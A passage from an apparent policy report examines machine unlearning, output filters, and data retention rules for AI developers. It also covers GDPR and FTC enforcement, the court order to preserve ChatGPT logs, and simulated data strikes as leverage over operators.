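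The same researchers made unlearning harder to reverse by training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as one that had never seen it. A version that takes less computing damages the old weights with random noise and then repairs them by imitation. At its strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computing, which is a small saving for an operator facing a single request.

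Other recent methods hold up better than those of 2024. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models gave the unwanted answers only 3% of the time after further training on other data. When the researchers retrained a model on two of the five topics they had removed, its accuracy on the other three rose to 15% after a long attack. Unlearning with the method in *KUDA* (2026) mostly survived compressing the model to four bits. Larger models also gave fairly encouraging results in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, keeping more of their other abilities after unlearning without consistently retaining more of the removed text.

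Approximate unlearning has thus become more durable, but durability is a weaker property than matching a retrained model. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct deleted text. After a standard approximate method, the attack exactly recovered about half of the deleted samples when the attacker could see the weights and about a quarter when the attacker could not, compared with one in twenty after retraining. Most of the other experiments removed a whole subject or a set of books. Good results there may not carry over to deletion requests, which would usually require an operator to remove scattered mentions of one person.

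### Output filters

An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and put a filter around the model. The filter might be a list of names to block, or a second model that looks for phone numbers and replaces them before the user sees the answer. Filters cost little and work immediately, but the data stays in the weights, so a user who finds a phrasing the filter misses can still get it.

A filter may require the operator to keep data it was supposed to delete. To block a woman's address, the system needs some record of the address or at least of her name. Bogen and colleagues note this tension, which is especially awkward under a storage limitation rule. Blocking specific people also creates a new risk, because an outsider who notices gaps in the model's answers might work out who asked for deletion.

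Suppressing data is sometimes legally sufficient. The CJEU ruled in 2019 that Google had to remove certain results from searches for a person's name in the EU, and Bogen and colleagues read the ruling as not necessarily requiring Google to delete the underlying data. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, the GDPR does not define deletion, so whether a technique qualifies depends on the case. The post describes approximate unlearning as unlikely to meet a standard of complete and permanent erasure, and filters as an imperfect alternative that some regulators have proposed.

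Whether filtering a model's answers legally counts as deletion makes little difference to the leverage that retention limits give over its operator. An operator that filters out a million people's names still has a model that learned to write, reason and recommend from their data.

### Finding a person's records

Whatever method an operator uses to remove someone's data, it must first know which records to remove. A company can easily find the chats attached to an account, but finding a person's data in web text is much harder because training sets are not organised by person. Someone may appear under a full name, a nickname or a username, and other people may have quoted their posts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a request to delete a man's pictures, which could cover only portraits of him, or also family photographs, or every street scene in which he walks past.

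A model can still memorise some of a person's data if the operator misses a few copies when deleting it. In the *Hubble* experiments described earlier, even four copies of a planted biography often left a detectable trace. So an operator that found 12 of 16 copies and retrained perfectly without them could still end up with a model that had partly memorised the biography.

The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) explains that, under the GDPR, an operator that doesn't need to identify people in its training data, and can show that it is unable to, may simply tell them so. It need not keep names, or the training data itself, just in case somebody makes a request. People can then help the operator find their data by supplying a username, a picture or the address of the web page where the data appeared. The CNIL suggests that developers index their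 data by web address so that they can use such information. To find out what a language model has memorised, a person might have to supply the prompts that bring out their data.

### Proving that the data is gone

If an operator says it has removed a person's data from a model, that person cannot confirm it by inspecting the weights. Training without the data could produce many different sets of weights, and training with it might produce some of the same ones. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore base the guarantee of removal on the operator carrying out SISA correctly. But they assume the operator is honest, and an outsider would need access to the training files and logs to check that the procedure was followed.

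Testing a model's answers is weaker evidence of deletion than it appears. Many studies count unlearning as successful if the model no longer gives the right answer. Yoon and colleagues object that a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score, whereas a model retrained without the data might still answer some questions from other sources. They want researchers to compare each unlearned model with a retrained one. When that is too expensive, they recommend using the best available substitute, such as a smaller model or the last version saved before training on the data, and stating the limits of the comparison. Even if the outputs matched closely, the experiment with Korean shows that there would still be doubt about whether the data's influence was gone.

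Morris and colleagues predict that no statistical test can tell whether the average record was in the training data of most current models. If so, a typical person cannot test whether an operator has removed her comment from a model. A large group might be able to test for removal. If thousands of people in one specialist forum withdrew their posts, the model should get worse at that subject, and they could check whether it had. But the model might stay good at the subject because it also learned from other websites.

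### Copies, backups and open weights

Organisations struggle to delete even ordinary files. The EDPB (2026) reported that some of the 764 organisations that replied to a coordinated investigation of the right to erasure used weak anonymisation in place of deletion. Organisations also had trouble setting retention periods and deleting data from backups, according to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*. An AI developer has further copies to deal with, including filtered and translated versions of its datasets and the weights it saved during training. SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each produces about a thousand saved sets of weights, and the operator must discard every set that was trained on the deleted record.

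Data can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a new model to imitate an older one (distillation) or train it on text the older one generated. If the older model was trained on someone's posts, the newer one may benefit from them without being trained on them directly. Deleting the posts and the older model would not remove that benefit.

When an operator erases a person's data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests contracts that require customers to run only up-to-date versions of a model. That can work when customers use the model through the operator's servers, because the operator can replace it there.

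Deletion works much less well for open weights, which anyone can download. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but has no practical way to make them. If the developer used approximate unlearning, anyone with the corrected weights can fine-tune the model and perhaps recover the data. Filters don't help, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Releasing the weights therefore weakens both the privacy of the people in the data and any leverage they might get from deletion.

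### Whether unlearning can do what policymakers expect

Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty researchers in computing, law and policy, argue that policymakers expect unlearning to solve problems it cannot solve even in principle. They attribute this expectation to a confusion between removing data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs.

Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it would not satisfy a law that demanded removal. Even removing the data does not guarantee that its content will stop appearing in outputs. The image model CommonCanvas was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still produce a close likeness of him because its training data included holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model retrained without any of a patient's records might still infer her illness from her age and address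 if it had learned from enough similar patients. Unlearning also cannot control what people do with outputs that look harmless, and it can damage abilities it was not meant to affect.

They conclude that policymakers should not expect technical methods to improve much soon, and should instead ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. They also suggest that in many cases people really want suppression.

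Yoon and colleagues agree that the word "unlearning" has come to cover too many things, but they would reserve it for methods that aim to match a retrained model and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. They would keep that aim even though they accept that retraining a leading model is often infeasible. Because it is, they want honesty about which guarantee a method gives. The methods of 2025 and 2026 that resist further training partly answer the pessimism of Bogen and colleagues, but mostly for suppression.

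The objection about Mickey Mouse matters a great deal for privacy and copyright, but much less for leverage. If an operator retrains without a group's data and the model gets worse, the group has some power, even if the model can still guess a few facts about its members. If the model is just as good, the group has learned that the operator didn't need its data. The other half of the argument is more damaging to leverage, because a regulator that accepts filters as a reasonable effort may protect people's privacy quite well while costing the operator almost nothing.

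### What the CNIL asks of operators

The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) starts from a stricter position than Bogen and colleagues. For a model that contains personal data, it makes retraining the default response to a valid request, provided that the operator still has the training data. The operator can collect requests and retrain periodically, using filters in the meantime. It normally has one month to respond to a request, plus two more if the work is complex or the requests are numerous. An operator that used the full three months for each batch would retrain about four times a year.

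Retraining is the default, but an operator that can show it is disproportionate may instead rely on effective filters that are hard to get around. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal data in outputs over a blacklist of people who have objected. Proportionality depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure could do, and what retraining would cost. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that describes public figures accurately. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

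The exception probably covers most requests to the developers of the largest models, the companies that data producers would most like to influence. A large group might have a stronger case than one person, since a single retraining could serve all its members. The CNIL also warns operators that, as methods improve, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

The condition about still holding the training data conflicts with storage limitation. An operator that deletes its training files promptly can no longer retrain the same model with one person's records removed. The CNIL accepts this and does not ask operators to keep data for retraining. A short retention period may therefore make it harder to remove someone's data from the existing weights, at least until the operator trains a new model from other data.

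### Deletion by date

Scheduled expiry avoids several of these problems. The operator can remove everything it collected before a certain date, so it does not have to find every mention of a person, handle requests one by one, or weigh each request against the cost of retraining. If it was going to train a new model anyway, leaving out the expired data takes no extra computing. An auditor could check the dates of the training files and whether training started from random weights, which would be easier than looking for traces of one person in the weights.

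Expiry would also suit SISA well. If each shard held one month's data, the operator could drop the oldest model from the vote when its month expired, without retraining anything. The operator would still face the cost and lower accuracy of running many small models.

How long a person's data influences the models in use depends on how often the operator trains a new one from scratch. Suppose an operator keeps training data for one year and trains a new model every two years, retiring the old one at once. A record collected just under a year before a training run goes into that model, which then stays in use for two years. In general, a record's influence can last for the retention period plus the time between new models, or three years in this example. The real figure would be longer, because training takes time and many operators keep older models available after releasing a new one.

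The development times that Anthropic cited to defend its retention period make two years plausible, but they don't show how often any company starts again with random weights. Operators seldom say whether they trained a new release from scratch or gave an older model more training. They have good reason to prefer further training, which needed much less computing in the simulated monthly updates described earlier.

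Continuing from old weights is the worst case for expiry, because the oldest data went in first and everything the model learned later builds on it. SISA has the same problem on a smaller scale. If an operator adds its slices in order of date, removing the oldest one means retraining from the beginning. If an operator always continues from its last model, expired data never drops out, although later training may gradually weaken its influence.

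Even an operator that retrains a model from scratch can scrape web pages again after its copies expire, if the pages are still online. Expiry would therefore have more effect on chats, searches and viewing histories.

Deleting data by date is more practical than deleting it by person. The operator also loses more, because removing a whole year's records weakens a model more than removing one person's. But an operator can avoid most of this loss by building new models on its old weights. A retention limit that applied only to files, and not to weights, would give it another reason to do so.

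## How retention limits are enforced and overridden

Retention limits make operators delete old data only if someone enforces them. So far, operators have mostly set their own retention periods, and European regulators have fined companies mainly for keeping former customers' records too long. Courts, safety teams and other laws also give operators reasons to keep data longer.

### What AI companies keep

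The table below lists the retention periods that three companies publish for personal accounts on their chatbots. It draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), as they stood between May and November 2026.

| | Claude (Anthropic) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | No fixed limit | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
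| Deleted chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
| Chat flagged as misuse | Up to 2 years | Longer if security requires it | Longer if security requires it |
| If the user allows training | A de-identified copy for up to 5 years | No stated effect | 18 months by default |
| If the user refuses training | No such copy | No stated effect | 72 hours |

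Google ties retention to training most tightly. A single setting, Keep Activity, controls whether Gemini saves a user's chats and whether Google may train on them. By default, Google keeps chats about 180 times as long when the setting is on as when it is off. A user who turns it off loses her saved history and some connected apps, so withholding training data makes the product worse for her, as in other data strikes.

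Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which introduced the five-year period, gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic promised in the announcement to keep the 30-day period for users who refused, but its help page counts the 30 days from when a user deletes a chat and sets no deletion date for chats left in the user's history. Refusing therefore makes less difference than the announcement suggested for users who never clear their history. If a user later withdraws permission, Anthropic excludes their chats from future training runs, but not from runs already under way or models already trained.

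OpenAI keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it, whether or not she allows training. It then erases the chat within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. The exception for de-identified chats could cover a lot of personal data, because people often reveal their identity in what they write. Chats that reveal someone's identity would still need a retention period under the GDPR, as would the copies that Anthropic keeps for five years.

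Google's exception covers chats that human reviewers have read. The reviewers mark poor answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes her copy. These chats are presumably among the most useful for training, so users cannot make Google delete the data it has put the most work into.

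Companies that pay for access usually get shorter periods. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes what business customers send through its API, which connects its models to their software, within 30 days. Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, gives the same figure for OpenAI in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company does not store their prompts and answers.

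Anthropic made an exception to those agreements in June 2026 for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. It required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

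*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic then offered eligible customers a way to use the model without retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this option is meant to last until customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI announced a similar monitoring system while promising to preserve zero retention.

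These customers got a retention rule changed within about three months, faster than any regulator in this section. They had contracts, could turn to a rival supplier, and could each refuse to buy. But they were protecting confidential material rather than charging for access to it. Anthropic does not train on business data by default, and OpenAI says the same of its own service. The retained data was for detecting misuse.

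By contrast, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on older models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being retired. If a model has memorised personal data, it is hard to argue that any particular purpose requires keeping its weights for the lifetime of the company. Research is the most promising justification, while keeping weights just to keep future options open sounds more like holding data in reserve.

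### Fines for keeping data too long

A breach of the storage limitation rule can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators tend to fine companies for several breaches at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a fine is for over-retention.

In January 2026, the CNIL fined Free Mobile, a French phone company, €27 million. An attacker had broken into the systems of Free Mobile and the related company Free in October 2024 and reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts. CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) lists three breaches by Free Mobile: keeping data too long, weak security, and a warning email that left out information its customers needed. The CNIL did not divide the fine among the three, so the decision doesn't show how much was for retention.

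The CNIL fined Free €15 million for poor security and an inadequate warning, and made no finding on retention. Free Mobile's fine was €12 million larger, but the difference does not measure its retention breach, because the CNIL set both fines partly according to each company's finances and the number of people affected. Enforcement Tracker's *FREE MOBILE*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, cites the storage limitation rule but classifies the violation as an information security one. Free Mobile's fine ranks 27th among the 3,072 in the database.

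The retention breach was still serious. According to Mondaq's *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR*, Free Mobile held data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, including 3 million that ended over ten years earlier. French companies need some of this data for their accounts, but Free Mobile had not separated what it needed from the rest. During the proceedings, it began sorting the data to keep only the accounting records for ten years. The CNIL gave it six months to finish sorting it.

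Earlier fines followed similar discoveries. In 2019 Berlin's authority fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million over an archive that had no means of deleting tenants' records. The company challenged the fine, and in December 2023 the CJEU ruled on when authorities may fine companies directly, but not on retention. In 2020 the CNIL fined the supermarket chain Carrefour €2.25 million for several breaches, including keeping loyalty-card data on more than 28 million customers who had been inactive for at least five years. In 2022 it fined the chat service Discord €800,000, also for several breaches. Discord had no written retention policy and held about 2.5 million French accounts that nobody had used for over three years.

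These companies mostly had to delete data about people who had already left. A phone company gains little from a contract that someone cancelled in 2014, and would hardly offer its customers anything to keep it. Such cases are also the easiest to prove, because a cancelled contract or an abandoned account gives the regulator a date to count from. A training set has no such date, at least while the operator is still developing models.

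In 2025, 32 European authorities took part in the EDPB's coordinated review of the right to erasure, some through formal investigations and others by gathering facts. The authorities found the weak anonymisation, unclear retention periods and uncleared backups described earlier. The 764 organisations largely reported on themselves, so actual practice may well be worse. The review covered many kinds of organisation, so its findings are weak evidence about AI developers in particular.

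No European authority is publicly known to have fined an AI developer specifically for keeping training data too long. The closest case involves Clearview AI, an American company that sells a search engine for faces. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and found that it had broken the storage limitation principle, among others. But the authority's main objection was that Clearview had no legal ground for collecting the photographs, and the case concerned a database that customers search, not specifically a training set. The same authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its legal ground for training and its lack of transparency, among other things. That decision was not based on retention, and OpenAI challenged it in court.

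### When a regulator can order a model deleted

A fine lets the operator keep the model, but the EDPB accepts that supervisory authorities can go further. In the same opinion that sets out the anonymity test, it says that if an operator developed a model by processing personal data unlawfully, an authority may impose a fine, temporarily limit processing, or order the operator to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority may order the operator to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided that this is proportionate. The authority can order erasure on its own initiative.

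When deciding which measure is proportionate, authorities may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider other ways for the operator to put things right, such as retraining. An operator can therefore offer to retrain the model instead of deleting it if retraining is cheap, or argue that losing the model would be out of proportion to the breach if retraining is very expensive. An authority would probably order deletion only if the breach was grave or the model was fairly small.

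The EDPB then works through three scenarios, which differ in who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data.

In the first, the company that trained the model unlawfully also runs it, and the model still contains personal data. The authority must judge case by case how far the original breach affects the running of the model. If it orders the company to delete certain data, the company may not keep processing that data in the model. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the authority must also take the breach into account, to the company's disadvantage, when weighing that interest against people's rights.

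In the second case, another company acquires the model with the personal data still inside. That company has to check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, and the check should be more thorough when the risks are greater. For example, it should ask where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a breach. If such a ruling is public, the company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the breach.

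The third scenario is much better for operators. A developer trains a model unlawfully but ensures that the finished model is anonymous. If the developer can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the original breach should not affect that operation. The developer could then profit indefinitely from data it had no right to use, which is the "data laundering" that Vincent and colleagues warned about. The EDPB adds that authorities can still act against the training itself and refers back to the full list of measures, which includes deleting the model. It does not explain how an authority could justify deleting a model that is free to operate. National law may also be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

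This part of the EDPB's opinion covers only operators that lacked a legal ground for processing, and leaves other breaches of the GDPR aside. It was not written with expired data in mind, so how it applies to over-retention probably depends on when the operator trained the model. Suppose an operator should have deleted its chats after a year. If it trained a model in month six and then forgot to delete the files, the training was lawful, and the authority would have reason to order only the deletion of the files. If it trained in month thirty, on chats it should already have deleted, it would struggle to show any legal ground for the training. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU treated the storage of overdue data as unlawful in much the same way. The EDPB's measures could then apply to the model trained in month thirty, unless the operator could show that the model was anonymous.

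### Model deletion in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. That year it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company gives up both the data and what it made from it.

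Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs, promised to delete the photographs of users who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. It also used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition, and the FTC alleged that it had misled many of them about this. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. It had to delete the models mainly because of how it had obtained and used the photographs, rather than because it had kept them too long.

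In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The closest American case to a penalty for keeping training data too long is the one against Amazon. In 2023 the FTC and the Department of Justice accused the company of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default, partly to improve its speech recognition, and of failing to honour some parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and the settlement barred it from creating or improving products with recordings that people had asked it to delete. But the settlement did not make Amazon give up its existing speech models, so the company kept most of the benefit of the old recordings.

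FTC orders are blunter than the measures the EDPB describes. They typically require a company to destroy everything it developed from the data, with no published weighing of the cost. Most are settlements, so the companies agreed to the terms and courts have rarely had to rule on them. The models in these cases were also specialised. Nobody knows whether the FTC would demand, or a court would approve, the deletion of a large language model trained on some unlawful data and a great deal of other data.

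The FTC also has no general retention limit to enforce. Outside a few areas, such as children's data, it mostly has to show that a company acted unfairly or deceived people, for instance by breaking a promise to delete data. A company that openly says it keeps chats for five years breaks no promise by doing so, which gives operators a reason to make few promises about deletion.

The rules are stricter for children under 13. The FTC amended its Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies may keep a child's personal information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes they collected it for, and never indefinitely. Each company must also publish a written retention policy stating why it needs the data and when it will delete it. The FTC set no maximum number of years, but parents and regulators can hold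 a company to the deletion date it publishes. Under the GDPR, an operator can sometimes state only the criteria it uses to decide how long to keep data.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for training on their articles without permission, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence.

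In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore ordered it to preserve all output logs from then on, including those that a user's request or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it to delete.

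OpenAI asked a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider, but he refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order covered most API customers and people with free and ordinary paid accounts, including those who had deleted their chats. According to Lightcap, it did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI had never stored.

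In October 2025, the publishers and OpenAI agreed to end the arrangement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) freed OpenAI from saving new chats after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats, wherever the users were, from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of them apparently small news sites. A few of the domains are Spanish or British, so some European chats probably remained on hold.

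The dispute over logs continued in January 2026, when the court upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The chats are a sample of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They alleged that it had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and logs.

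OpenAI had to lock the preserved chats away and could use them only to meet its legal obligations, so it gained no training data. Users who deleted their chats lost some privacy but still deprived OpenAI of training material, so the order weakens the leverage argument less than it first appears to. But anyone who wants people to delete their data in protest now has to admit that a court may order a copy to be kept.

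The publishers' position complicates the argument more, because they are also data producers, whose articles OpenAI trained on, yet they wanted the logs kept. Logs can show whether a chatbot repeats an author's work or draws readers away from it, and a publisher with that evidence can demand a better settlement. A strict retention limit would have destroyed some of that evidence. Such a limit can therefore strengthen chat users' position against a company while weakening that of authors seeking payment from it.

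### Which duties really conflict with storage limitation

For about four and a half months, the New York order made OpenAI keep Europeans' chats that EU law might have required it to delete. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a ground for keeping data only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so an American court order does not count. OpenAI could have cited the exception to the right to erasure for data that is necessary for legal claims, but it is hard to see how every European's deleted chats were necessary to a dispute about American newspapers. On whether the order broke the GDPR, Lightcap said only that OpenAI had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand did not meet its privacy standards. The agreement to release European chats from preservation removed most of the conflict and suggests that both sides could manage without them.

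Record-keeping duties under the EU's AI Act conflict with storage limitation much less than operators might suggest. The Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log their activity automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An operator required to keep a log for six months has a purpose for keeping it that long, and complies with both laws by deleting it afterwards. Suppliers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but this documentation describes the training data and need not include it. An operator could therefore delete the data while keeping a precise account of its sources and filtering.

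One provision of the Act, however, gives developers a reason to keep data. Authorities can demand access to the datasets behind a high-risk system, and a developer that has deleted them cannot provide them. The Act does not require developers to keep the data for this reason, but a cautious lawyer might advise them to.

Testing for bias is another common reason for keeping personal data, since a developer can't tell whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which. The Act allows developers to use such sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Like the GDPR, it limits how long they can keep the data, which they have to delete once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first.

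Security is harder to assess because nobody outside the company can easily check how much data it needs. Anthropic gives a specific reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days and then deletes it automatically, which is roughly what the GDPR requires. Its retention periods for flagged chats are more open to question. It keeps the text for up to two years and its safety software's scores for up to seven, and because the flagging is automatic, some flagged chats will be harmless. A company watching for repeat offenders might need the scores for longer than the text, but Anthropic does not explain why it chose seven years. As with training data, a regulator that doubted the period would have to ask the company for its reasons.

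## Turning expiry into collective bargaining power

Even a well-enforced retention limit gives data producers little power unless enough of them can jointly threaten to stop supplying data. Simulations suggest that a data strike can hurt a small recommender system, but the same people would usually achieve more by giving their data to a rival. The biggest recent protest against an AI company, the QuitGPT boycott of 2026, threatened the company's revenue much more than its data supply.

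### Simulated data strikes

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) provides the first estimates of what a data strike could achieve. It simulates strikes against a film recommender, using two public datasets from the website MovieLens. One contains 1 million ratings by 6,040 people, and the other 20 million ratings by about 138,000.

In each run, the researchers picked strikers at random, removed all their ratings and trained the recommender on the rest. Strikers made up between 0.01% and 99% of users. They kept using the service, but it could only offer them a general list ranked by average rating. The researchers compared these strikes with boycotts, in which people leave the service altogether.

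They measured the share of "hits" the recommender found. For a user who had given at least four stars to ten of the test films, for instance, they checked how many of those ten were in the recommender's top ten. With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of hits on the smaller dataset. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, mostly because hits for the users who left no longer counted. A strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%.

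The loss of 0.7 percentage points was half of what personalisation had added over the general list, which was only about 1.4 points. Most hits don't depend on personal data, because people tend to rate films they like, so even a random list does fairly well. With 37.5% of users on strike, the recommender was no better than a standard algorithm from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that such small differences are worth a lot of money, since Netflix has credited personalisation with $1 billion in revenue.

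On the larger dataset, a strike by 30% of users removed only 37% of the benefit of personalisation, even though it involved 41,400 people instead of 1,800. Much of the loss fell on the strikers themselves. If all users benefit equally from personalisation, the total benefit drops by 30% when 30% of users give it up. The rest of the loss implies that non-strikers lost about 29% of their benefit on the smaller dataset, but only about 10% on the larger one.

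A commercial service has far more data than either dataset, so its other users would probably notice even less. Quartz overstated the results when it reported that a strike by 30% of Netflix users, about 55 million people, would halve the predictive power of Netflix's recommendations. The figure of one half comes from the smaller dataset and refers to the recommendations' advantage over a general list.

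Vincent and colleagues considered 30% realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28–35% of consumers had boycotted or bought a product for political reasons. But those surveys covered every kind of cause and company. A data strike requires people to act against the same company at the same time, and the simulation did not include how anyone would organise that.

The simulated strikers also withdrew all their past ratings, and the operator retrained without them. If real strikers only stopped rating new films, the operator would still have their old ratings and the damage would build up slowly. Withholding new data alone works best where there is no old data, as with reviews of a new television programme.

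### Strikes by people with similar tastes

A strike by a group with unusual tastes can hurt people who share those tastes more than it hurts other users. In a second set of simulations, Vincent and colleagues had half the members of a group strike, then measured the effect on the other half. A strike by horror fans hurt other horror fans more than six times as much as it hurt everyone else. When half of the women struck, hits fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for the remaining users. The effect was generally more concentrated for groups whose viewing differed more from the average, though the correlation was moderate (0.55).

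This lets small groups affect even a very large service, but it hurts the people they most need to recruit. Horror fans who get bad recommendations might join the strike or switch services, or they might blame the strikers. The tactic also works only if the operator cares about the niche. The operator would presumably compare its profit from horror fans with the cost of giving in.

### Giving data to a competitor

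Data producers can also help a rival through conscious data contribution. They can give a company a copy of their data without first taking it away from another. In Vincent and Hecht's *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (2021), a large company starts with a full dataset and a small competitor has only what users give it. The researchers trained the same kind of model for both companies and scored the competitor by

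(competitor's performance − baseline) / (large company's performance − baseline)

The baseline is the performance a company could achieve with almost no data. A score of 0.8 means the competitor achieved 80% of the large company's improvement over that baseline. The table shows what share of users had to contribute for the competitor to reach each score on four tasks.

| Task | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.8 | Score of 0.9 |
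|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Recognising objects in pictures | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

When a fifth of users contributed data, the competitor reached at least 80% on every task. Deleting the same users' data from the large company added little, raising the score by at most 0.05 at 30% participation.

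For the two recommenders, these scores cover only people who had given the competitor their data. The competitor had no history for anyone else, so when Vincent and Hecht tested it on a sample of all users, its advantage grew only in proportion to the number of contributors. A competitor also needs money, computing power and customers. In 2015, many dissatisfied Reddit users moved to alternatives such as Voat, which closed five years later while Reddit continued to operate.

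A short retention period could hinder this tactic. Users can export only what the operator still holds, so a film fan with ten years of ratings would have less to give a competitor if the operator had deleted nine years' worth. She would have to export her data regularly, before it expired.

### Why large datasets and old weights protect operators

Both studies reflect the diminishing returns described earlier. Suppose again that a model's error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. If a fifth of users withdraw their data, the operator's error rises by about 2.3%. If they give the same data to a competitor that had none, the competitor's error is only about 17% higher than the operator's was before the withdrawal. The contribution helps the competitor more than the strike hurts the operator because each additional record reduces error less as a dataset grows.

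Under this formula, the damage from a strike depends on the share of users who take part. A million strikers would raise the error by about 1% for a service with 10 million users, but by about 0.01% for one with a billion.

The operator can also keep using the model it trained before the strike, which is the "data laundering" mentioned earlier. Vincent and colleagues conclude that deletion strikes will be only as effective as the law is at making companies retrain or delete their models.

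Even without a legal dispute, laundering gives the operator time. If it trains a new model every two years and a strike starts just after a training run, the missing data won't affect its current model, though that model will gradually become outdated. The strikers have to hold out until the next run, and if the operator then builds on its old weights, the strike will affect it even less. Services that use recent records directly are more exposed. For example, a live traffic map would get worse within minutes if enough drivers stopped sharing their location.

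### Small groups with scarce knowledge

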